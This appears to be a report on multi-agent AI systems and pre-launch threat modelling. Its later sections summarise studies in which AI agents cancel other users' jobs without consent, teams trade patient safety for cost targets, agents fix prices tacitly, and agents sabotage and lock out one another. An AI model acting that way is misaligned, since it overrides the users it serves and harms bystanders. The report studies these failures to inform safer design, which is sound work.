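- In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply.
- 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.
- 64.6% of the comments that the researchers classified had no argumentative connection to what they answered.

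Larger discussions had more back-and-forth than these averages suggest. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 or more comments had no replies to comments, although even long discussions rarely went more than a few levels deep. They also found that posts lost attention as they aged, much as they do on human platforms. Statistical resemblance to a human community is therefore a poor guide to whether agents are achieving anything together.

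Agents often wrote instructions for one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found language that could prompt action in 18.4% of early posts, and those posts drew more warnings in reply than others did. The paper's word list includes "use" and "should", so it probably picks up a lot of ordinary advice. The paper has no data on whether any agent carried out the instructions.

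### The patchwork hypothesis

Weak cooperation on one social network doesn't show what better-connected agents could do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any task that people routinely perform, may first appear in a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety research instead assumes that AGI will be a single model, which its developer could test before release. A network might have no single developer, and so nobody responsible for testing it as a whole.

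They illustrate the idea with a financial analysis report. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates trends from those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four can do financial analysis alone, so the analysis is an aggregate function.

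The example works only while each agent is limited. An agent that can search, read filings and run code doesn't need the other three, and such agents are now common. Tomašev and colleagues argue that cheaper specialists will remain in demand even where one model could do everything, because a top model costs too much for most jobs. Their example also has a coordinator that somebody designed, but they think a patchwork could form without one if agents can find each other and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

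The hypothesis depends on three conditions:

- **Protocols.** Agents need common standards for communicating and for using tools. The paper names the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.
- **Discovery.** An agent needs a way to find others with the skill it lacks, such as a public registry.
- **Low integration cost.** If connecting agents is expensive or awkward, the network stays sparse. If it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

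Much of this already exists. Ruan lists both protocols, a payment standard that lets agents pay each other small sums, and OpenClaw's registry, from which any agent can get a skill without permission. Ruan found far less that governs these connections. The OpenClaw ecosystem had at most 19% of the 64 functions that a working society needs according to one sociological theory. The exact percentage depends on accepting the theory, but the imbalance is easy to see without it.

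A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. To catch this early, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also watch for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. On the public evidence, Moltbook shows none of these signs, but this doesn't refute the paper, which is explicitly about future networks.

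### Whether more agents can do more

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of whether teams of agents outperform single agents. The study covered 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration used either one agent or one of four team designs, in which the agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both of the last two. Prompts, tools and computing budget stayed the same throughout.

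On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This task is close to the DeepMind example, and the result is the best experimental support for it. On web browsing, a team whose agents talked among themselves scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. But on a planning task, where each step depends on earlier ones, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. When a team divides a fixed computing budget, each agent can do less reasoning, and the agents lose detail when they compress what they know into messages. By the study's measure, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times.

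Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task set. If that holds generally, a patchwork of agents will add less as models improve. The threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations.

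These experiments test whether it is better to divide a fixed budget among several agents. In an open network, the total budget grows because each new owner pays for another agent, which may also have access that the others lack. For example, one person's agent might read a warehouse's stock list while another's reads a delivery firm's timetable. Together they could predict a shortage that neither could predict alone, however clever it was, because neither can see both documents. Differences in access may therefore matter more than differences in skill for consumer agents, but we can learn little about access from the 260 configurations because they all used the same tools.

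Stronger evidence that large numbers help came in 2026, from companies running thousands of agents at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a longstanding mathematical problem, as Davenport (2026) describes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* and the linked VentureBeat report confirms. The VentureBeat report adds that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data. Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026) with the philosopher Christian List also mentions swarms solving maths problems, and in it Franklin, a co-author of the patchwork paper, says that agents can combine into something more competent than any one of them.

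Agents can succeed in mathematics without complementary skills, though. If a single attempt at a proof has one chance in 2,000 of working, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99.3%. The agents could be identical and never communicate, provided that somebody can reliably recognise a correct proof. Sharing findings might improve the results. Kilo, a company that has released its own agent swarm, reports that agents in a group chat got better results on hard problems for less money because they stopped duplicating work. To separate the effect of cooperation from that of repetition, a test would have to give the same amount of computing to agents that cannot communicate.

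### Why a directed swarm differs from an unplanned network

OpenAI's agents had one operator, who chose the problem, paid for every attempt and could judge the results. Agents that belong to thousands of people have no single operator to do these things. Moltbook is an intermediate case, because its agents have separate owners but follow instructions in the same file.

| | Directed swarm | Moltbook | Unplanned network |
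|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The operator | Each owner, plus whoever edits the file | Each owner separately |
| Who divides the work? | The operator or a coordinating agent | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who checks the combined result? | The operator | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Who can stop it? | The operator | Moltbook can close the site, but not switch off the agents | Each owner can stop one agent |

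The success of directed swarms therefore shows that many agents can achieve a lot when somebody organises them, but it is weak evidence that agents will organise themselves across thousands of households. Even a single operator may not have close control of a swarm. Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most and wants large swarms outlawed. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), Baronchelli describes one operator's agents coordinating through a shared message board without a commander.

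Someone could also start directing a network that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a patchwork could emerge suddenly if someone introduced a better way of dividing tasks among existing agents. A file that many agents already fetch would be an obvious place to introduce it. Owners who had agreed to a social feature would then be contributing to a project they had never heard of, and each agent's share of the work might look ordinary. Nothing indicates that anyone has tried this through Moltbook. The March rewrite suggests that it would take more than editing a file, since agents quickly followed the instruction to post less but hardly changed how they treated one another.

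When nobody directs the agents, it is much harder to say who authorized the result. Baronchelli (2026) argues in *Who governs the swarm?* that an owner authorizes each bargain an agent makes, but nobody authorizes the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. Those prices and terms still limit what every owner can get, and they may not be visible in any one agent. In an experiment by Baronchelli, a group developed a preference that none of its members showed alone.

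### Safety in the shared environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) conclude that making each agent safe will not be enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. Fewer captains may turn back next time, because those who ignored the warning were rewarded. Bariach and Law call populations of agents "unruly swarms" when their behaviour "cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". They expect such swarms because well-behaved agents do not necessarily add up to a well-behaved group, and because any real environment will also contain agents that are badly aligned or deliberately unaligned. They still regard training safe agents as essential, but want equally serious work on the conditions and incentives under which agents meet.

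The fishing example depends on somebody responding to the reward. Agents on Moltbook mostly could not, because they gained nothing by participating and, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, kept no memory between sessions. In a market, the owners could respond by replacing a scrupulous purchasing agent with one that gets better deals. No model would have to change for this to happen, and a developer who tested the scrupulous agent in isolation would not foresee it.

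Moltbook provides simpler evidence for the essay's main claim. When its operators changed one file, posting across the network halved within days, without retraining or a decision by any owner. Other habits survived all six edits, including the agents' flattering tone and their near-identical descriptions of themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models, so the models' developers would have to fix them, since changing the environment could not.

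Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it. On Moltbook, that person could at least try to contact whoever edits heartbeat.md, the file the agents share. If agents interact directly and have no shared file, there may be nobody to contact.

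## Listing what a fleet could do before it ships

Months before launch, a product's design documents describe its sensors, its stored data and the commands it will accept. A small team can use those documents to work out many of the things the devices could do together as a fleet.

### Four steps on paper

1. List what one unit senses, what it stores and for how long, and what it can do. Include abilities the product doesn't use yet, such as a microphone that ships switched off.
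2. List what the operator can do with all the units together: which data it can query, which records it can combine, and which commands it can send.
3. Multiply by the number of units expected in a few years, and write down what the total could do. The five mechanisms described earlier, from coverage to correlated action, serve as prompts.
4. Ask who would want each result: the company itself, the police, a criminal, a rival firm or an owner's jealous partner. Allow "nobody" as an answer, since correlated action can happen without anyone wanting it.

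The third step is the easiest to skip, because a product team usually thinks about one device and one customer. It helps to write each function as a plain action, such as "name everyone who attended a protest", because "location privacy risk" is too vague for anyone to approve or refuse. In the fourth step, the team should also check what each interested party can already legally demand.

### An assistant with two million users

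Suppose a company plans to launch an AI assistant that can read its user's email and calendar and locate their phone. The company expects two million users in a country of 40 million people, or one person in 20.

Each assistant logs the location of its owner's phone every five minutes and keeps the readings for a year. It also keeps a searchable index of the owner's mail. It can send email, move appointments, suggest places to meet and give its owner a news briefing at seven each morning. The operator stores the data on its own servers, where staff can query it. The operator can also change the instructions that every assistant follows.

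Two million phones produce 576 million location readings a day. If 10,000 people join a demonstration, about 500 of them will be users, and the operator can name them. The email index covers many more people, including some who have never used the assistant. If users are spread evenly through the population, a non-user who exchanges email with 100 people has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of having at least one user among them. The operator would therefore hold some of the correspondence of nearly everyone who exchanges email with that many people.

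The table ranks seven functions of this fleet, using scores from 1 to 5 for harm and ease. A harm score of 1 means a nuisance, and 5 means someone could lose their life or liberty. An ease score of 1 means the function requires new hardware, 3 means it requires new software or some outside event, and 5 means it takes a single query or changed setting.

| What the fleet could do | How | Who would want it | Harm | Ease | Decide before launch? |
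|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the people who were at a protest or a clinic | Search the location logs by place and time | Police, a hostile government, a blackmailer | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Find out where a named person will be on Thursday, even if they are not a user | Search everyone's mail and calendars | A jealous partner with a staff login, police | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Learn of a merger before the announcement | Compare the mail and calendars of one firm's staff | The operator, a rival, a share trader | 4 | 4 | Yes |
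| Send a regulator 20,000 differently worded letters | Instruct 1% of the assistants to write one each | A lobbyist, an intruder | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Start a run on a bank | Many assistants repeat one rumour in the morning briefing | Nobody, or someone betting against the bank | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Divert trade to cafés that pay for it | Suggest them as meeting places | The operator | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Spot a flu outbreak early | Count cancelled meetings and emails about illness | Health officials | 2 | 3 | No |

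In the last column, a function needs a decision before launch if its harm is 4 or 5, whatever its ease, or if its harm is 3 and its ease is at least 4. The scores are judgements, and two reviewers could easily differ by a point. Ease is more useful here than likelihood because reviewers can tell from the design how much work a function would take, but nobody can say before launch how often someone will try it.

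Some of the six decisions overlap. The first three functions all depend on staff being able to query every user's data, so one decision about that access would largely settle all three. The flu count can wait because somebody would have to build it first and would need permission then.

The bank run is the easiest to overlook, because each briefing might look sensible by itself. At a bank with 300,000 customers, about 15,000 would hear the same rumour at seven in the morning.

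### Privacy threat modelling

A team that starts with a blank page will miss things, and several established methods can prompt it. The best known for privacy is LINDDUN, from the Belgian university KU Leuven. The analyst draws a diagram of where data comes from, which processes use it, where it is stored and where it passes to a less trusted party. They then check the diagram for seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the name:

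- Linking: connecting records to learn more about a person or group.
- Identifying: working out who someone is.
- Non-repudiation: leaving evidence that prevents someone from denying what they did.
- Detecting: learning that someone is involved, even without reading their data.
- Data disclosure: collecting, keeping or sharing too much.
- Unawareness and unintervenability: leaving people uninformed or unable to object.
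- Non-compliance: departing from law or good practice.

MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* turns these into plain questions, such as whether a service keeps logs longer than necessary. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* gives an example that also shows who would want the data. Where abortion is illegal, police could request a woman's searches for nearby clinics as evidence against her.

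Beginners can use the method. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues tried a 35-card version on a design for a shared electric car charging point. None of the analysts had used LINDDUN before. The team had deliberately included a flaw in the design by letting an outside forecasting company receive detailed meter readings from individual households. Using the cards, they found the flaw and threats they had not foreseen. They could not assess the "detecting" threat category, because it depended on details the design did not yet specify, such as error messages. The test was easy, since the same team planted the flaw and looked for it. They also cite earlier studies in which students' LINDDUN results were satisfactorily correct but not complete enough.

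The method can also be applied to AI agents. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, extended it and analysed an assistant that books travel, orders food and writes messages. They found 98 privacy threats, only 9 of which relied on the categories they had added for generative AI. In an earlier analysis of a chatbot for a company's staff, they noted that an outside AI provider could build profiles from employees' questions and reuse them for advertising or resale, a form of function creep they identified through analysis rather than by observing it.

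LINDDUN does not rank the threats it identifies. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) points to a complementary method, PRIAM, that estimates how severe each privacy risk is. A more serious gap for fleets is that a data flow diagram can show all two million users as one box labelled "user". An analyst would probably notice that the assistant stores locations, but might not think of the 500 names at the demonstration without doing the multiplication. LINDDUN also covers only threats to privacy, so an analyst using it would not find the bank run.

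### Contextual integrity

A reviewer with a diagram of where information goes still needs a way to judge whether it should go there. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five things to specify about a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed.

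Suppose Priya emails a colleague to say she will miss Thursday's meeting because of a hospital scan. The colleague's assistant moves the meeting and writes "Priya has a scan" in an invitation to 12 people. Her medical information has now reached people she did not choose to tell. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three typical ways an agent can make this kind of mistake. The agent can share more detail than the task needs, share with too wide an audience, such as a group thread, or leave out the fact itself but include enough context for the reader to deduce it.

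A chain of flows can also do harm even when each step looks acceptable. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical cancer survivor whose national law lets them keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot remembers the conversation and drafts answers that leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that each step is lawful, so a reviewer who checks the steps separately will find nothing wrong.

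A team can look for such chains by tracing a piece of information from the person who first disclosed it to the last decision it might affect. But the chatbot's maker cannot see inside the insurer's software, so it would have to guess at the last step.

Contextual integrity has weaknesses. Some information flows are too new to have norms, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that it may then be impossible to say whether they are appropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant settings hard to identify in advance. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), the theory also leaves out facts inferred from other data, and it can justify harmful practices once they are established.

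Function creep is hard to catch because a new use becomes the norm if nobody challenges it for long enough. A team can guard against this by writing down at launch what owners and bystanders expect the product to do, and judging later uses against that record.

### System-theoretic hazard analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering and is better suited to harms like the bank run. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it using accidents in which no part failed. In one, a car-rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' movement triggered the devices, which worked as their designers intended. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

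Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps, which apply to the assistant as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent and decide what belongs to the system. Here the loss is the collapse of a sound bank.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive. The operator instructs the assistants, the assistants advise their owners, and the owners move their money.
3. Look for commands or actions that would be unsafe.
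4. Work out how each of them could come about.

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four ways a command can be hazardous: it can be missing, unsafe in itself, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. In the morning briefing, an assistant could leave out a genuine warning, repeat a false one, deliver it in the same minute as 15,000 others, or keep repeating it after the bank has disproved it.

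Drawing the feedback also shows that the design gives the operator no way to see how many assistants are giving the same advice, so the operator would not know that it needed to intervene.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. STPA can still miss scenarios, because the analysis starts from the losses a team names, and a team that never thinks of a bank run is unlikely to find one. STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, so the team needs another way to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

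### Two frameworks for AI agents

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework classifies agents by what they can do. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) ask the reviewer to examine an agent's components (its model, instructions, tools and memory), the design of the system around it, and its capabilities, such as making payments or running code. They prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several. For example, "sends email" stays on the assistant's list whichever mail service it uses.

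A standard register lists the risks for each of these elements. The reviewer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that meet the organisation's threshold on both. For a hypothetical research agent, this cuts 38 risks to 10, which require 17 controls.

The shorter list is easier to manage, but cutting a list of aggregate functions this way could remove the wrong ones. The research agent's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If ease stood in for likelihood, the bank run would score 4 for impact but only 3 for likelihood, so it would be dropped. Khoo and colleagues also warn that risks from combinations of capabilities can remain after controls are applied. Their procedure also doesn't account for how many people will use the same agent.

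*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, starts from the group instead. It argues that some failures can't be reduced to failures of individual agents, so the organisation has to govern the system as a whole. A reviewer looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely without being failures themselves, and so can identify a danger without finding a faulty agent. The framework links each risk factor to the failures it can cause, and each failure to controls that might prevent or limit it.

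One of its examples is a market with a few main sellers, such as energy retail, where AI agents shop for many households. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The risk factor is correlated action, which a reviewer can anticipate from the design. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions. No single step is decisive in such a case, so better records would not identify a culprit.

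The framework sorts systems into those governed by one organisation, those governed by several organisations under shared rules, and those with no common authority. The assistant fits the first category only loosely, because one operator runs every copy but two million owners give the instructions. Once an assistant emails a shop whose AI agent replies, the system includes an agent the operator doesn't control. The framework is written for organisations and doesn't directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, so anyone reviewing a consumer fleet has to adapt it.

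### The Collingridge dilemma

A sceptic could object that all this is guesswork. This objection is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI agents make the first half of the dilemma worse. Conventional risk assessment calls for a complete list of a system's activities, and Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. Many such agents never get beyond experiments because assessors will not approve them. One alternative Reid and colleagues raise is to gather evidence about an agent over time, as an employer does with an apprentice, though they add that an AI cannot be held accountable in the same way.

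Listing what a fleet could do is easier than predicting what people will do with it. In 2020, anyone could have seen that TraceTogether's record of who had been near whom would interest Singapore's detectives, though nobody could have known which murder case would lead them to it. The law that gave police access was already in force. The minister overlooked that law, which is a much easier mistake to avoid than a bad forecast.

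Some functions are also harder to change late than others. Ring could redesign its encryption long after launch, whereas the Sacramento meter searches went on for more than a decade before a court restricted them. So the team should estimate how hard each function on the list would be to remove after a year of use. Keeping the assistant's location history on the phone is fairly easy before launch, but would be much harder once other features relied on the central copy. Leveson and Thomas give the same reason for starting STPA while a product is still a concept.

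The dilemma is strongest where a function depends on later inventions. In 2016, a reviewer of doorbell cameras could have listed "search every clip for a person" but would have scored it low for ease, because AI had not yet made such searches practical. That score would now be wrong, so a team needs to rescore its list whenever the technology improves.

### What a list can and cannot find

| Kind of function | What a list can do | Example |
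|---|---|---|
| Searching or combining data the operator holds | Find it | Police use of contact-tracing records |
| Commanding the whole fleet | Find it, but not predict how AI agents will respond | Moltbook's rewritten instruction file |
| Many agents reacting alike | Find that it could happen, but not how large the effect would be | The run on a bank |
| Combining the fleet with outside data or agents | Find some cases | The cancer survivor's insurance form |
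| Using tools that owners connect later | Miss most cases | An assistant that gains access to a payment account |
| New abilities or habits that arise between agents | Miss most cases | A group preference that no single agent showed |

Even with a fixed set of tools, a list cannot cover everything an agent will do. As *Privacy Conductor* notes, the model chooses what to look up as it works, so nobody knows in advance which documents it will access. Reid and colleagues also warn of "emergent collective agency", in which a population of agents gains abilities or goals that none of its members has. Testers have to run the agents together to find out whether that happens. The list can still include conditions that make it more likely, such as agents that run for months or can change the services they share, so that testers know where to start.

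## Testing many agents together

To find out whether thousands of assistants would repeat the same rumour, a developer has to run many copies in one shared setting and measure what happens to the group and to the people it affects. Researchers have begun running these population tests, most of them in 2026.

### Why tests of one agent miss group effects

Most safety tests give one agent a task and grade what it does, so they cannot detect correlated action.

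Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, show how much such tests can miss. They ran groups of 16 AI agents, each of which had to finish one job before a deadline using either of two simulated servers. At the crucial stage, nine agents still had a job to finish and one round remained. One server had just recovered from a failure and could take six jobs, while the other could take two. A delayed status report still listed the recovered server as down, but the researchers showed all nine agents a record of a job that had just succeeded there.

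Although the record was correct, groups of agents running on each of the five models tested left capacity unused. Four of the models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sent nearly every job to the recovered server and completed about six of the eight jobs possible. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. Choosing the same server as everyone else was not even in an individual agent's interest, because if the other eight all choose the recovered server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of a place there and a certain place at the smaller one.

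The researchers then put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Both arrangements used the same prompts equally often, so only the grouping changed. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the recovered server 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. Testing these agents one at a time would therefore have shown almost no difference, but the average group completed 5.1 jobs with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones.

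Gemini groups gained in the same way, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every job to the recovered server whatever the numbers, even when told how many agents were competing. It spread its jobs only when given a rule that assigned servers by number. Crowding did no harm when the group had six jobs left instead of nine, or when it had a second round in which to finish. A population test therefore has to include a realistic shortage, or it may pass agents that would fail in use.

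### How to set up a population test

A group of agents could perform poorly because the task is too hard, resources are too scarce, or the agents get in one another's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares four set-ups to tell these explanations apart.

| Set-up | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| One agent with no competing users | Whether the model can do the task at all |
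| One coordinator acting for every user | How well one agent does when it knows every request |
| Separate agents that cannot message one another | What happens when each looks after its own user |
| Separate agents that can message one another | Whether communication helps |

Agents may still signal to one another without a messaging channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents played a pricing game, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. A test that scored only the agents' profits would count this as a success, so it also needs a score for how customers fare.

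Testers should vary the number of agents, because the effects of group size are not always proportional. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction in a simple coordination game can amplify a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect of group size is non-linear and differs between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers groups of 20 to 500 agents. The agents' tendency to follow the majority held steady or rose slightly in larger groups, while their built-in bias tended to shrink.

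Copies of one model with the same instructions behave very much alike, so the inputs to a test need to be chosen carefully. In one Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents with no way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models. A test with identical inputs therefore shows something close to the worst case, and a second test should give each agent its own owner, messages and history.

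A developer could test the bank run for the assistant with two million users by running 100 copies, each with a different invented owner, and putting the same false rumour in their morning news. The developer would count how many briefings repeat the rumour and how many advise moving money, then repeat the test with staggered briefing times and different news sources. The test would measure harm to bystanders by how much money leaves the bank, since withdrawals put its other customers at risk.

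Each group run counts as one observation, however many agents are in it. Ezaki and colleagues collected 216 decisions per condition in the number test, but based their statistics on the 24 groups that made them. They also found that the same prompts could give different results from batch to batch. Without the success record, Haiku agents chose the recovered server 26% of the time in one batch and 45% in another. A developer who tests only one batch before launch could easily be misled.

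Apart from a search for security flaws in real open-source software, the experiments described here took place in simulated or purpose-built settings, so no patient or investor came to harm. All of them used real AI models as the agents except a model of personal finance, which used simple rules instead.

### Separate agents that share one resource

*Worse Together* covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each and usually 20 runs per scenario. Each user had a separate agent working on their request, but all the agents drew on the same limited resource. The models were capable of handling the individual requests, and no user was trying to harm another.

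In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of what the best possible plan would achieve. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't, while a single coordinator using the same model scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three cases, scoring 12% with messages, 2% without them and 32% as a single coordinator.

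Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Teams also used much of the budget on jobs that never finished.

Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Agents running on the OpenAI and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the affected users had not agreed to it. A developer who looked only at the group's total score would pick the model that overrides people most often, so the test should also record what each user got.

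The other settings were a queue for merging software changes before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings arranged by personal assistants. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, but for different reasons. The table gives the results for Opus 5. Its percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | Team with messages | Coordinator | A fix that helped the team |
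|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator with 4 and 8 users |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | A lead, a known priority order and an early decision to drop the last item, which gave 97% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | Firmer booking instructions, which gave 95.3% |
| Group orders and bookings | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

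The clinic test directly scored what happened to bystanders. To fit in an urgent patient, agents had to move someone else's routine appointment, and a run counted as a success only if they rebooked that person too. Opus 5 agents often offered the urgent patient a later day instead of moving anyone. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when their agents could message one another and 81.0% when they could not, perhaps because agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

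In the group bookings, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Somebody almost always sent that request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun and 47% when only a team lead could check out.

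Adding a lead can even hurt a team's performance. In the hardest release scenario, adding one without any guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Agents that knew the release manager's priorities reached 97% with no lead. The lower-scoring teams had lacked a shared way to decide whose work came first.

The teams that beat the coordinator had guidance it lacked. In the computing test, the researchers told the leads to put the budget where it did the most good, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. In the release test, the improved teams knew the priority order and the coordinator did not. So separate agents can do very well with good instructions, but it is unclear whether they would beat a coordinator with the same instructions.

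### When safety is nobody's job

The agents in *Worse Together* had different users. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed that source of conflict by giving a team one shared task, but found that the team could still behave less safely than a single agent.

One task was to write software that decides whether a hospital patient needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the average to at least $1,445.

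Teams of one manager and eight programmers gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but the pattern did not hold when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points, which suggests that a good result on one team task is a poor predictor of results on another.

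Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In teams, it was less common for any agent to test the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. The AI model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them.

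People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but this becomes dangerous when no agent's task includes checking whether the whole product is safe. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably solve this problem, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole product and could change any agent's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The study used only Claude models, so the remedy may not work for teams that mix different models.

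A fleet of consumer agents has no manager who could appoint a safety lead, so the more useful part of this study for a developer is probably its method of recording whether anyone looked for harm, noticed it and acted. A team that produces safe software without anyone checking may have done so by chance, and its next project may be unsafe.

### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents cannot all succeed. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents running on every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out.

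Nobody had told the agents to fight, and each order was reasonable by itself. The same could happen with consumer agents, for instance if separated parents each told their own agent to set the dates of the children's holiday.

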